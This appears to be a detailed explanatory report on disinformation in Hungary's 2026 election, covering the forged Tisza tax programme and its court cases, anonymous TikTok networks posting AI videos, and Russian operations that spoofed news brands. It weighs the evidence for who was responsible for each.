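Index published two documents on Tisza's supposed tax plans about three months apart, and later accounts often confuse them. Mérték, for example, dates the 600-page programme to September 2025, but it appeared in late November.

The first document was a short memo about raising personal income tax, dated 17 July and addressed to Tisza's leadership. It was supposedly written by the party's "economic cabinet", but Daily News Hungary notes that Tisza had no such body. Other pro-government outlets took up the memo in August 2025. Nobody has offered evidence that AI wrote it.

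Fidesz supporters had some reason to find the memo believable. Magyar Nemzet's *Unmasked* (2025) describes a Tisza forum in Etyek, where the party's vice-president, Zoltán Tarr, said there were countless things the party could not talk about. "Elections must be won, and after that anything is possible," he added. The makers of the telephone video later had Magyar say almost the same thing. Journalists were right to press Tisza on what Tarr meant, but the remark is evidence that the party was holding something back, not that it was planning any particular tax.

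In November, Index published an unsigned article about what it presented as Tisza's full economic programme, a 600-page document titled "Hungary's Economic Convergence Program 2027–2035". Magyar Nemzet's *PM Orban Finds One Good Thing About the Tisza Party’s Austerity Package* (2025) names Áron Dálnoki, who had voted for a multi-rate income tax in a show of hands at Etyek, as the supposed lead author.

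On 25 November, Magyar Nemzet's *Brutal HUF 1300bn Austerity Plan* (2025) went through the contents in detail. According to the newspaper, Tisza would:

- tax monthly earnings above 416,000 forints (about €1,100) at 22% and those above 1.25 million at 33%
- cut family tax relief by 30% for middle-income households and by half for richer ones
- levy 6.5% a year on the wealth of people with more than 500 million forints
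- abolish the child care allowance and end free healthcare for children
- replace state pensions and health insurance with private funds
- charge owners 18,000 forints (just under €50) a year for every dog and cat

Few parties would write a programme like this, because it would anger almost everybody, including pensioners, parents and beer drinkers. Magyar Nemzet treated it as genuine and said several signatures authenticated the chapters.

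Orbán did the same a week later, writing on Facebook, "I saw one good thing in it: it only exists on paper." He also called it a "left-wing austerity package". The prime minister's official website, miniszterelnok.hu, reproduced his post in *Tisza's austerity package released*, which gave the claim the authority of the state as well as the party.

Tisza immediately said the document was fabricated, and in early December it filed a criminal complaint for defamation. In January, Magyar promised to present the "real government program, not the 600-page forgery", according to Telex's *The Tisza Party is ready for regime change and ready to govern* (2026). Daily News Hungary's *Less taxes for the less fortunate, leaving Russian energy* reports that the party eventually published a 240-page programme, which more than a thousand experts had helped to write. Until then, voters had no full Tisza programme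 to compare with the forgery, which made the denial less convincing.

### What the courts decided

Tisza and its opponents fought over the two documents and a tabloid edition in at least four sets of proceedings.

| Date | Publication | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Memo, in Index | No correction needed, because the article was opinion |
| November 2025 | Memo, in other pro-government outlets | Correction ordered |
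| December 2025 | Memo, in Index | Appeal court orders a new hearing |
| December 2025 | Special edition of Bors | Temporary ban on distribution |
| February 2026 | Memo, in Index | Correction ordered |
| February 2026 | 600-page programme, in Index | Correction ordered; Index announces an appeal |
| After the election | 600-page programme, in Index | Index publishes a correction after a final ruling |

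The sources disagree on which outlets lost in November. XpatLoop's *Index Lied* (2025), relying on a Facebook post by Magyar, says Ripost and Magyar Nemzet had to publish the correction, while Mérték names Ripost and Mandiner. XpatLoop's headline was also premature, since Index's case over the memo continued until February.

Index mainly argued that it had only expressed an opinion, because its headline said only that Tisza "may be preparing" a tax increase. The first court accepted this. But the argument is weak if readers come away believing that a document is real, because whether a party wrote something is a question of fact.

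In the case over the 600 pages, the court heard from Index's editor-in-chief and Tisza's tax adviser, András Kármán. It ordered a much shorter correction than Tisza had asked for. Daily News Hungary reported that, according to the rulings, the document lacked official markings and misdescribed the party's internal structure. Index eventually acknowledged that the material was not connected to Tisza and that all the claims it had based on the material were unfounded. Index also had to pay 500,000 forints (€1,370) in legal costs.

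By then Magyar had won the election. He complained that Index had printed the correction in small type at the bottom of the page, after running the original story on its front page for days.

### Did AI write the programme?

The courts found that the programme was not Tisza's, but the evidence that AI wrote it is weaker. After the February ruling, Magyar said the court had established that AI had "hallucinated" some of the references, meaning the cited works did not exist. Language models often make this mistake because they produce text by predicting likely words, which can result in a convincing title for a study that nobody wrote.

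But Magyar had just won the case and had good reason to emphasise the most embarrassing finding. Daily News Hungary's report of his post also places the references in Index's article, so it is unclear whether they came from the 600 pages. A human forger can invent sources too, and a few invented references would not show that AI wrote the rest.

Krekó, Demény and colleagues call the programme "AI-written" in *Hungary's 2026 Election*, and Mérték also says AI generated it, but neither explains how they know. Somebody probably used AI for at least part of the document, because inventing 600 pages of tax policy by hand would take a lot of work, and a language model can generate them quickly. It is not known how much of the text AI wrote or which program the forger used.

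Who ordered the forgery is also unproven. Konrad Bleyer-Simon, a European University Institute researcher and co-author of the Political Capital study, said that Fidesz, Orbán's party, created the document and leaked it to Index (Desmarais, 2026, *Fabricating proof*). Fidesz used the document and benefited from it, but the reported rulings do not establish who made it.

### Into the letterbox

The government spread the tax claims through a "national consultation", a strongly leading questionnaire that it posted to voters. Nyomtass te is, an activist newsletter that readers print and hand out, puts the disclosed cost of printing and postage at 4 billion forints (over €10 million). The campaign group aHang, cited by Mérték, found that the government advertised the consultation in 374 newspapers, websites and stations and spent more than 8 billion forints on the campaign. About 1.6 million people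 replied, roughly one in five eligible voters.

The government probably wrote the consultation questions before the forged 600-page programme appeared, since staff of the television channel TV2 were already showing Facebook users how to fill in the questionnaire in November. Magyar and the newsletter both say that the government based the consultation on the forgery, but the August memo and the remarks of Tisza politicians are more likely sources. When the programme appeared, Orbán's side could present it as confirmation of what it had been saying all autumn.

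In December, the government separately mailed pensioners a Christmas magazine that repeated the cut quotation from Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi about conscription. The false quotation could therefore reach older people who had never seen the clip on Facebook.

**The "Tisza package".** In December the Mediaworks tabloid Bors published a free special edition about Tisza's alleged tax and austerity plans. It was meant for every household. Krekó and colleagues write that it went to all of them, but it probably didn't, since Mérték reports that several newspaper carriers refused to deliver the package. Mérték also reports that Mediaworks printed more than four million copies of Bors's special editions, which dealt with the "Tisza tax" and the horrors of war.

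A Budapest court then temporarily banned the edition, in print and online. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian tabloid defies court ruling over Tisza Party misinformation*, the court reasoned that the tax plans in Bors differed fundamentally from the documents Tisza had officially released, so the publisher should have known they were misleading. The court also reasoned that distributing them on such a scale would harm the party more than press freedom could justify. The ban applied immediately, even if the publisher appealed.

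Bors and Mediaworks called this an "unprecedented attack on freedom of speech and the press" and complained that the court had decided within half a day, without properly examining the content or giving them a real chance to respond. Their complaint has some merit, because stopping a newspaper before people can read it is drastic, especially during a campaign, and a party's official documents can't prove that it has no secret plans. But Bors claimed that such plans existed, so it was up to Bors to show that they were genuine.

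Pro-government figures also attacked the judge, claiming that the judge's name and address matched an entry in leaked data from Tisza's app, and Miklós Szánthó, head of the Center for Fundamental Rights, spoke of a "Tisza-supporting judge", according to Hungarian Conservative's *Szánthó*. A confirmed match would have been a good reason to ask for another judge, but it would not have shown that the judge was an activist. Nobody presented evidence that the judge had any connection to the party.

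Bors said that the edition's distributor, Medialog, had received no formal ban and that delivery would continue. Mérték confirms that Mediaworks kept handing out copies in several places. Magyar threatened to sue Medialog for billions of forints and asked supporters to report any further deliveries.

Unlike Facebook posts, printed material let the campaign reach people who don't use social media, and no platform could remove or label it. A court could ban it, but by then the carriers already had the copies. It is also much harder to tell how many people read the "Tisza package" than how many times the "Tisza Santa" was played on Facebook, because print has no play counts.

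## What did the anonymous TikTok accounts post, and who ran them?

Dozens of TikTok accounts with invented names and AI-made profile pictures posted videos against Magyar. Fidesz and NEM published their AI videos under their own names, but nobody has publicly proved who ran these accounts. The operator was most likely someone on the pro-government side in Hungary, but the evidence is circumstantial and doesn't rule out Russian involvement.

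In March and April 2026, three groups investigated activity on TikTok. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, and Lakmusz each looked for accounts that posted AI videos. The Romanian investigative outlet Context studied the comments users posted during Viktor Orbán's live broadcasts.

### Film stars and talking vegetables

In *Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary’s Orbán*, which NewsGuard published on 20 March, Lee and Roache (2026) counted 34 anonymous accounts that had posted hundreds of AI videos. The videos had about 10 million views in total. Twenty-two of the accounts were created within two days in January, and all 34 used either an AI-generated profile picture or a graphic with the Hungarian flag. Lee and Roache ran some of the videos through AI-detection software and sent TikTok a sample of the accounts.

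NEM's video of the conscription raid got about as many plays on Facebook as these 34 accounts together got on TikTok. The comparison is rough, because NEM paid to promote its videos and the two platforms may count views differently. But it suggests the anonymous accounts were a smaller part of the AI campaign than the number of videos they posted implies.

Many of the videos were silly, with teddy bears, vegetables, Disney characters and toddlers complaining about Magyar or Zelensky. An account called "Hunywood" posted deepfakes of the actors Johnny Depp and Leonardo DiCaprio and the boxer Jake Paul. In one, Depp sits in a luxury restaurant, remarks on how cheap the electricity there was and says this will change if Magyar wins. That video had 13,000 views after two days, and the account's 13 videos of the three men had 105,000 in total.

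Other accounts were more serious. One, called "What if", showed a future Hungary in which drag queens teach in schools and a rainbow flag hangs next to the national one. Many videos warned that Magyar would send Hungarian men to fight for Ukraine, which Fidesz was also saying under its own name. An account called BrüsszelÜzem ("Brussels Operation") posted fabricated news reports about Magyar's supposed anger problem.

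Hunywood labelled its videos as AI-generated, but BrüsszelÜzem did not label its news reports, which were easier to mistake for real footage. Few viewers would have believed that Johnny Depp was worried about Hungarian electricity prices, but a newsreader is a much more plausible source of information about a politician. Hunywood's label also didn't show who published the videos, so viewers who knew that Depp was artificial could still think the account was an ordinary Hungarian's hobby.

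### A network that grew back

Lakmusz began monitoring a group of TikTok channels on 17 March. In *The Matryoshka’s operation has been activated*, it initially counted 17 channels, all launched that month. Their characters included a young girl, an elderly professor, a football fan and Miklós Zrínyi, a name shared by two national heroes who fought the Ottomans. Another character was Magyar after an injection of "truth serum".

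The truth serum let the makers attribute any plan to Magyar and present it as what he really thought, although viewers could see that the scene was invented. Balázs Orbán had used much the same reasoning to defend the pension deepfake, saying that he was exposing Tisza's true intentions, but that video looked like a real speech.

Lakmusz called the channels "high-reach" in its text and "fringe" in its headline. It reported that they reached tens of thousands of people, which fits "fringe" better. Six of the 17 channels had disappeared from TikTok by the time Lakmusz published the article.

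Three weeks later, two days before the vote, Lakmusz's *A very busy week with political ads worth 2 million forints* reported a much longer list of at least 63 TikTok accounts and 17 Facebook pages. Together they had posted at least 3,000 videos, an average of almost 40 each. A campaign with actors and a film crew could hardly have produced so many, but the number of videos does not show that many people watched them.

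Lakmusz treated the accounts as one network because their videos were similar in length, they posted at a similar rate, and some descriptions used similar wording to warn that the content was AI-generated. Similar length is weak evidence, because people making short videos for the same platform tend to use the same formats. The shared warning is stronger evidence, since unrelated people would rarely write the same disclaimer unless they had copied it from the same template or program. Viewers who read those descriptions could also learn that the videos were AI-generated.

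According to EDMO's *Weekly Pulse* (2026), TikTok removed many of the accounts for coordinated or inauthentic behaviour. New ones kept replacing them, so the 63 accounts are probably a running total, with fewer active at any one time. The Facebook pages continued with almost no disruption.

### Comments during Orbán's broadcasts

Context worked with a technology company, Qriton, to look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) on TikTok. For *CIB Analysis*, Biro, Timofte and colleagues collected 257,667 comments from 19 live sessions that Orbán hosted between 18 and 29 March, and analysed them with Qriton's software. The comments came from 12,558 users, an average of about 20 each. The researchers found identical text pasted hundreds or thousands of times during a single broadcast. They concluded that the purpose was to crowd out real discussion, not to persuade anyone.

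Context considered a network of 105 accounts inauthentic, and this is the number usually quoted from this work. It appears in *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), in which Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues from the civil-society group Alliance4Europe and Political Capital reviewed how platforms handled the election. If all 105 accounts commented on the 19 broadcasts, they made up less than 1% of the users there.

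Thousands of identical comments are strong evidence of coordination but weaker evidence of fake accounts, because real supporters may also paste the same slogan into a live chat. Biro and colleagues mention both automation and people copying text "on instruction", and those people could be real supporters, such as the members of Orbán's Fight Club.

It is also unclear how much discussion there was to crowd out, because Orbán's broadcasts mainly attract his supporters. Critics may have come to heckle, in which case burying their comments would have been useful. TikTok told Political Capital that it had detected no current violations by the 105 accounts.

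This investigation has the loosest connection to AI of the three. Context's findings concern what the accounts wrote in the chat, not videos they made, and repeating a comment doesn't require a generative model.

### Do the accounts overlap?

Writers sometimes mention the three findings together, as if they described one network.

| Investigation | Accounts | What they posted |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 20 March | 34 on TikTok | Hundreds of AI videos, about 10 million views |
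| Lakmusz, March | 17 on TikTok | AI videos that reached tens of thousands of people |
| Lakmusz, April | At least 63 on TikTok and 17 on Facebook | At least 3,000 videos |
| Context, March | 105 on TikTok | Repeated comments |

The 22 NewsGuard accounts created in January can't be among the first 17 channels Lakmusz found, which all opened in March, so at most 12 accounts could be on both lists. Lakmusz's longer April list may include some of NewsGuard's accounts, but nobody has published a comparison. Nobody has matched Context's commenters with the accounts that posted videos either. Adding up all the counts gives about 200 TikTok accounts, but some may be counted twice.

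Similar characters and messages are not enough reason to merge the lists either. Talking toddlers and fake professors are easy to copy, and a Fidesz supporter could have started a channel after seeing someone else's.

### What TikTok found

On 18 March, TikTok told NewsGuard, "We have banned these accounts for being part of a covert influence operation". TikTok was better placed than any outside researcher to see whether the same people controlled several accounts, because a platform can see which devices and connections its users log in from. The company also said it had disrupted the same operation before, which fits Lakmusz's description of somebody replacing the accounts that TikTok deleted.

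TikTok's reply is the best evidence that NewsGuard had found an organised campaign and not just like-minded users. But Lee and Roache had sent TikTok only a sample of the accounts, so the company may not have examined all 34. TikTok also didn't say who was behind the operation or how the company had detected it.

The reply weakens MCC Brussels's claim, made earlier that month, that there was no evidence of a systematic campaign capable of influencing the election. A covert operation that comes back after a takedown is systematic, but 10 million views don't show whether it could influence the election.

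TikTok had been removing Hungarian networks for months. Daily News Hungary's *TikTok now warns users of Hungarian government-related content* reports that TikTok's November 2025 transparency report described 95 fake accounts that promoted pro-Fidesz messages and had more than 131,000 followers. By the time NewsGuard published, TikTok said it had removed four networks aimed at Hungarian politics in four months, including one that had amplified criticism of Tisza.

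Shortly before the vote, the number of covert networks TikTok had acted against since December reached six. TikTok said that most of them spread narratives favourable to Fidesz, while some of the smaller ones criticised Fidesz and Orbán, according to The Record's *TikTok removes covert networks ahead of Hungary vote as disinformation concerns grow*. Nobody has shown that Tisza ran any of the networks that criticised Fidesz.

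Since December TikTok had also banned more than 300 accounts that impersonated Hungarian candidates and elected officials. Earlier in 2025, somebody had created fake profiles of opposition members of the European Parliament and attributed false statements to them, according to Atlatszo's *Fake TikTok accounts are impersonating hungarian opposition MEPs*. A pro-Fidesz outlet quoted one of the fake accounts as real. Tisza suspected the Fight Club, but its suspicion is weak evidence because the accounts targeted the party.

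TikTok put a "Hungarian state-controlled media" label on the accounts of Mandiner, Origo, Magyar Nemzet, Hír TV and many other outlets whose owners it could identify. The label did not restrict the accounts, and the outlets could appeal. Such a label could not work for an account like Hunywood, because viewers, and perhaps TikTok too, did not know who controlled it.

Outsiders can check almost none of TikTok's figures. Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by a Berlin-based civil liberties group, warns that the platform's transparency tools are poorly suited to independent research. A low number of publicly documented cases could mean either that TikTok enforced its rules well or that researchers could not see the violations. The company also has an interest in reporting takedowns, because EU law requires it to reduce risks to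 elections.

Liberties considered covert outreach to influencers and coordinated inauthentic amplification main risks on TikTok. It found limited public evidence of people offering small influencers money for political videos. TikTok bans this as political advertising, but a paid opinion from a real person is much harder to detect than 22 accounts opened in two days.

### Who was responsible?

The creation dates and TikTok's finding are good evidence that somebody coordinated the accounts NewsGuard identified, but they don't show who. The videos supported Fidesz, so a Fidesz supporter is the obvious suspect, though someone else could have made them to help Magyar's opponents.

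The best clue that the operator was Hungarian is Lakmusz's April finding that roughly half of the pages from its initial search followed a TikTok channel linked to a celebrity close to the government. These pages also followed a journalist at a pro-government newspaper who had trained at Megafon, the influencer group that promoted Fidesz.

Many people follow the celebrity, so the accounts' link to the journalist is more informative. It is hard to see why so many supposedly unrelated accounts would follow the same journalist. A careless operator might have followed a colleague or used the accounts to raise that person's follower count. But anyone can follow a public account without its owner's involvement, and a foreign operator might do so to look Hungarian. The link is a good reason to investigate the journalist's circle, but it falls well short of proving that either person ran the network.

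Lakmusz was inconsistent about who ran the accounts. In March, it published its findings under the heading "Fidesz’s AI campaign on TikTok has really taken off", but in April it wrote that it was hard to tell who was behind the pages, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

Similar operations had supported Fidesz before the TikTok accounts appeared. Lakmusz's *Young, attractive, fans of football, Orbán and relationship drama* (2025) described nearly a hundred Facebook profiles with AI-generated lives that systematically spread pro-government content. Whoever ran them had evidently put a lot of work into making them seem real. In November, for example, two of the profiles, Cintia and Zoltán, announced that they were a couple, and most of their friends congratulated them.

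In March 2026, Telex linked an advertising network to the fake Facebook profiles it had uncovered earlier and to the wider pro-government camp, although the alleged sponsor of some of the ads denied involvement. These cases show that covert pro-Fidesz campaigning already existed in Hungary, which makes a domestic operator on TikTok more plausible, but none of them ties a particular person to the AI videos.

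In June 2026, after the election, *18 éves, de már vásároltak tőle botfiókokat képviselőknek és megafonosoknak* (Német, 2026) described an 18-year-old who admitted selling engagement from automated accounts. One of the seller's biggest clients had bought likes, followers and views for Megafon accounts. The seller, called Máté in the article, had started out by steering Instagram users to OnlyFans models' paid content, according to PCW Plus' *Botfiókokkal turbózhatták fel magyar politikai szereplők eléréseit*.

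This is one seller's account, and it concerns known influencers, not the anonymous channels. Still, the seller is a plausible local supplier of the kind of service a covert network might use. If clients in Hungarian politics could buy views, some of the 10 million views that NewsGuard counted may not have come from real people.

**The Russian hypothesis.** According to EDMO, the Financial Times reported in March that the Kremlin had endorsed an election plan by the Social Design Agency, a Russian company known for spreading disinformation in Western countries. RBC-Ukraine reported that the agency planned to publish memes, videos and infographics that looked locally made. The agency wanted no direct contact with the Hungarian government because open Russian support could hurt Orbán.

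The anonymous accounts match this description, but so would almost any covert campaign on TikTok. Timing is a better test. The agency had reportedly been monitoring Hungarian media since February, while most of the accounts NewsGuard identified dated from January. A Russian operator could still have opened or bought them in advance, but the reported plan is a poor explanation for them. It fits the channels that appeared in March better.

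EDMO also considered the methods of the network Lakmusz found similar to those of Russian-style operations. NewsGuard had earlier found 50 anonymous TikTok accounts that attacked President Maia Sandu's side before an election in Moldova. Botond Feledy, a Hungarian political scientist, told NewsGuard that Fidesz's weak position might have prompted a late Russian "emergency intervention". But the methods are cheap and publicly known, so a Hungarian campaigner who had read about Moldova could have copied them.

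Magyar predicted on 10 March that Fidesz, with the help of Russian intelligence, would launch a smear campaign on TikTok like the one in Moldova. Most of the accounts had already existed for weeks when he wrote the post, so his prediction is not evidence of who made them, even though NewsGuard's report ten days later seemed to confirm it.

The Kremlin and Orbán's government both denied Russian interference to the Financial Times. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, suggested that the newspaper was relying on fakes, and the Hungarian government called the claims a "leftwing fake accusation". Both denials concerned the reported plan and came before NewsGuard published. Neither government replied when NewsGuard asked for comment.

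The fakes that researchers have attributed to a Russian group look rather different from the TikTok posts. The Matryoshka bot network, for example, posted English-language videos with the logos of real organisations, mainly on X and Telegram, and few Hungarians seem to have noticed them. The TikTok accounts posted in Hungarian about electricity bills and conscription. A Russian team could have done that too, especially with AI to write the scripts, but for now the follow links and the earlier networks make it more likely that somebody in Hungary ran the accounts.

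The accounts may also have had more than one operator. TikTok counted six covert networks, some of them working against each other, and the accounts NewsGuard found in January may not have had the same owner as the channels Lakmusz found in March.

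## Which fakes imitated news brands, and what was Russia's part?

Some fakes imitated trusted organisations such as Euronews, Reuters and Human Rights Watch, while the anonymous TikTok accounts posed as ordinary Hungarians. Researchers attribute most of the imitations to two Russian operations, Matryoshka and Storm-1516. There is good evidence that both targeted the election, but far fewer Hungarians seem to have seen their fakes than the videos from Fidesz and NEM.

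*Spoofing* means copying a real organisation's name, logo or website design to make a fake look authentic. The makers invent a story and put it in a video or article with the organisation's logo. They often build a copy of its website at a similar address, so they can link to it as the source. One account posts the link first, and others soon repeat it in nearly the same words. If the story catches on, people unconnected to the makers share it too, and readers can no longer tell where it began.

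Some of the fakes attributed to Russia did not copy a news brand. They appeared on the websites of invented outlets or, in one case, on a copy of Tisza's website.

| Fake | What it copied | Evidence of AI | Reported spread | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magyar insults Trump (March) | Euronews | Narrator's voice | Thousands of views for some copies | Storm-1516 |
| Ukrainian hackers attack Hungary (March) | Microsoft | None reported | No figure | Matryoshka |
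| Magyar will bring back conscription (April) | Tisza's website | None reported | More than 20,000 people through two ads | Storm-1516 |
| Magyar plans a coup (April) | No real brand reported | None reported | Tens of thousands, together with the conscription story | Storm-1516 |
| Magyar in "dirty pants" (March) | Nothing | The pictures of Magyar | No figure | Storm-1516 ("likely") |

### The "senile grandpa" video

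Magyar spoke at a rally in Nagykanizsa on 22 March. By the next evening, X users were sharing a video with the Euronews logo in which a female narrator says Magyar called Donald Trump "a senile grandpa who keeps forgetting where he is". The narrator also says he promised to withdraw from two agreements with the United States, on nuclear energy and defence.

Malashenko (2026), in *Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyár Did NOT Call Trump 'A Senile Grandpa'*, checked the story for the American fact-checking site Lead Stories. She found the full recording of the rally on Magyar's YouTube channel, and an automatic transcript, translated into English, did not contain the insult. She also ran the narrator's voice through two AI detectors, which gave probabilities of 99% and 91.4% that it was AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the recording is better evidence. It shows that the quotation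 was false whether or not AI generated the voice.

The pictures of Magyar were real and nobody imitated his voice, so the video was not a deepfake. AI supplied the narration, but the deception depended mostly on the Euronews logo and the copied website. The fake web address differed from the real one only by an extra "us", and somebody had registered it four days before Malashenko looked it up. The Russian-backed Global Fact-Checking Network also called the video a fake, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

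Euronews exposed the fake that used its name. *Impersonating Euronews* (Paternoster and Batista Cabanas, 2026) reported that the makers had put a real journalist's byline on the article. Mostly anonymous accounts posted the video in quick succession with similar captions, and X's location tool placed them in the United States and Africa.

It is less clear how many people saw it. Paternoster and Batista Cabanas found copies with thousands of views, while Alice Lee of NewsGuard later told Desmarais that the claim drew a lot of attention on X. Both could be right, since views across many copies can add up, but neither gave a total.

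Veridica's *The Russian Playbook*, an opinion article on a Romanian fact-checking site, argues that the story was meant to turn Hungarian voters against Magyar. That may have been part of the plan, but an English-language post on X was a poor way to reach them and better suited to Trump's supporters in the United States, whose government openly backed Orbán.

On 7 April, the day Vice President JD Vance appeared with Orbán in Budapest, an X account posted a fake Sky News report that Magyar was withdrawing from the election. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Sky News Report Falsely Claims Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyar*, found that Sky News had reported no such thing. The lie would have been damaging in Hungarian, but in English it was unlikely to reach many voters, and those it did reach could easily see that Magyar was still campaigning.

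### Matryoshka and the false Microsoft report

Matryoshka is a network of automated and hijacked accounts that spreads short fake videos, usually with a Western organisation's logo. Bot Blocker (also called Antibot4Navalny), a group that tracks pro-Russian bots, named it after the Russian nesting doll because one set of bots hides another, according to the Russian investigative site The Insider.

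The first five videos about Hungary that Bot Blocker found used the logos of Radio France Internationale, Human Rights Watch, Euronews, the Institute for the Study of War and Reuters. According to the fake Reuters video, Zelensky insulted Orbán's voters in an interview with Politico, and the editors cut the remark before publication. The supposed cut explained in advance why nobody could find the remark in the interview.

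On 17 March, a video with Microsoft's logo claimed that Ukrainian hackers were attacking Hungarian government websites, airports and banks. Lee and Roache found no such report from Microsoft or any credible news outlet, and Microsoft did not answer their questions. Microsoft is not a news organisation, but people would expect it to know about hacking, so its logo probably made the story more believable than a newspaper's would have. Lee and Roache did not report testing the video for AI, and its makers may not have needed AI to add the logo.

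Most of Matryoshka's other stories also attacked Ukraine. One, with Le Monde's name on it, accused a Ukrainian artist of poisoning Hungarian dogs. Another claimed that Zelensky had sent an "HIV squad" of women to infect Hungarian men. These stories were so outlandish that they would mainly have appealed to people who already thought the worst of Ukrainians.

A more worrying set of videos was about violence against Orbán. Telex's *Russian bot network spreads fake news about assassination attempt against Orbán* (2026) reports that one video, presented as a Deutsche Welle report, claimed that Ukrainian refugees had died while trying to set off a bomb near his office. Another post claimed that the acting head of Ukraine's security service had published Orbán's home addresses.

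The makers of the videos could have got the idea from a public remark by Zelensky. On 5 March, he said that if someone in the EU blocked aid to Ukraine, he would give that person's address to his armed forces. He named nobody, but Hungary was blocking the aid at the time. Antibot4Navalny told the Kyiv Post, in *‘Kill Orbán’*, that Matryoshka normally just reacts to public events. The videos could also have been preparation for a Russian plan, though that explanation is less simple. The Washington Post had reported that a unit of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, discussed staging an assassination attempt on Orbán to help him win.

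The Deutsche Welle video had about 100,000 views on X, as did most of Matryoshka's other posts there. This is suspicious because view counts on real posts vary a lot. Antibot4Navalny told Lakmusz that the operators had probably inflated the numbers, for instance by using click farms, which sell fake views. Neither group found that the first five videos had reached a mass audience in Hungary.

Lakmusz had received links to those videos by email, probably from the network itself. EDMO suggests that one aim may be to get fact-checkers to write about the fakes, which spreads the story and makes the operation look more powerful than it is. If so, the large number of articles about Matryoshka is a poor guide to its influence on voters.

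### Storm-1516 and the stories for Hungarian readers

Storm-1516 makes fewer fakes than Matryoshka but puts more work into each. It typically publishes a long article on a new website and adds a video, which a circle of friendly accounts promotes. Researchers at Clemson University first identified the operation in 2023. Telex's *Russian-backed smear campaign launched against Orbán critic Methodist pastor* (2026) reports that US Treasury sanctions documents and a Washington Post investigation connect it closely to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

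In Hungary, it also seems to have bought Facebook ads. These were much more likely to reach voters than posts on X, which few Hungarians use for politics. The first large case was a 20 February article on a site called Oknyomozó Riport ("Investigative Report"), which accused Gábor Iványi, a Methodist pastor and critic of Orbán, of abusing children. The article offered no evidence but mentioned three times that Magyar supported the pastor. Lakmusz's *Russian disinformation campaigns against Hungarian opposition figures, 457 political ads* reports that the site's Facebook page was listed as a tyre dealer and that its ads reached nearly 100,000 people. Iványi denied the accusations and pressed charges.

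A month later, another invented news site accused the politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi and his cousin of recruiting young Hungarians to fight in Ukraine. The only evidence was a leaflet with Ruszin-Szendi's email address and the phone number of his cousin's company. The leaflet was fake, although the phone number was real, according to Lakmusz's *Weber’s words manipulated, a very expensive toilet and the real effects of Russian interference*. A Facebook page called Heart of Hungary, listed as an equestrian group, ran five ads for the story. Meta removed one, but another stayed up for a week and reached nearly 100,000 people. A third site tried to connect Ágnes Forsthoffer, Tisza's vice-president, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

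In the last days of the campaign, a story spread that Magyar had told a rally that Hungary needed conscription to prepare for war. Posts on X and Facebook illustrated it with an image that looked like a news broadcast. The makers also put the claim on a copy of Tisza's website, a good choice because voters checking the story would look for the party's own words. In its real manifesto, Tisza says it "will not reintroduce conscription".

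*How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary's elections* (Paternoster, 2026) reports that two Facebook ads spreading the claim reached more than 20,000 people in Hungary, most of them over 50. The page that placed them was listed as a beauty salon, but there was no trace of a salon with that name in Hungary. Paternoster writes that one ad linked to Tisza's party website. If this is the campaign that Lakmusz found, the link more likely led to the copy of that site, since the real one would have contradicted the ad.

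Another article claimed that Magyar and Manfred Weber, the leader of the EPP, were planning a coup in case Tisza lost. It cited a supposedly leaked message on Signal, the encrypted messaging app. Typed messages are among the easiest evidence to forge, and forging them requires no AI. Lakmusz found that one Facebook page had advertised both this article and the copied website, which together reached tens of thousands of people. Matryoshka's videos were about a different alleged coup, a Ukrainian-backed one against Orbán.

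The same Facebook page had earlier promoted pictures of Magyar standing in a church in dirty pants. They came from a video that appeared around 1 March and presented the dirt as a result of drug use. The video was fabricated, according to *Disinformation update* by the Gnida Project, a group of researchers who track Russian disinformation. Lakmusz cites the group for the finding that AI generated the images. Of the five fakes in the table, this is the only one that fits the definition of a deepfake, and it didn't copy any brand. Like NEM's straitjacket video, it presented Magyar as unwell, but it was much more plausible.

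### How good is the evidence of Russian involvement?

Most of the attributions to Storm-1516 come from the Gnida Project, which compares new fakes with older ones. It looks at which accounts spread a story first, whether a new website appeared at the same time and how the video was made. Many of the Hungarian videos, for example, were vertical, with unusual dimensions.

The accounts that promoted the fakes are stronger evidence of a Russian link than the format or the websites. A format is easy to copy and anyone can register a website, but a Hungarian imitator could not easily get the same group of foreign accounts to promote a story about Tisza. Together, this evidence makes a Russian link much more likely than the style of the videos alone would, though it does not show who ordered a particular fake.

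Two other research groups found signs of the same operation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, identified six websites linked to Storm-1516, including the copy of Euronews, all registered within two weeks. In *Hungary for more?*, Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026) of Clemson University describe a network that included marketing accounts with links to Africa and influencers who were probably paid. Defense One's *Orbán's loss won't stop Russian influence campaigns, but it shows they're beatable* (2026) reports that the Clemson researchers counted 11 Storm-1516 stories about Hungary, several of which got thousands of reposts. They also found 36 TikTok accounts that had built up 10,000 to 80,000 followers with commercial content and turned to politics after the start of 2026.

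The evidence of a Russian origin is strongest for the Trump video, which the Gnida Project, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and NewsGuard all link to Storm-1516. It is weaker for the "dirty pants" video, which the Gnida Project calls only a "likely" Storm-1516 campaign. Lakmusz left out that qualification. For the "coup" story, the evidence seems to be mainly that the Facebook page advertising it had also advertised the conscription story. The inference is reasonable, but an advertiser for hire could work for more than one client.

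Some details don't fit Storm-1516's usual methods. The Gnida Project says that it rarely uses Facebook ads and often hires contractors who know the local language. A local contractor could explain the ads, but would be unlikely to write the poor Hungarian in the article about Iványi. The makers may have used different people, or machine translation, for different stories.

Two Russian operations, Matryoshka and Storm-1516, both use stolen news logos, so a logo alone doesn't show which of them made a fake. Specialists disagree about this too. An Armenian news outlet attributed a fake carrying the outlet's logo to Matryoshka, but the Gnida Project attributed it to Storm-1516. False posts about Magyar continued after the election, and Euronews (2026) found no evidence that pro-Kremlin networks were behind those later posts.

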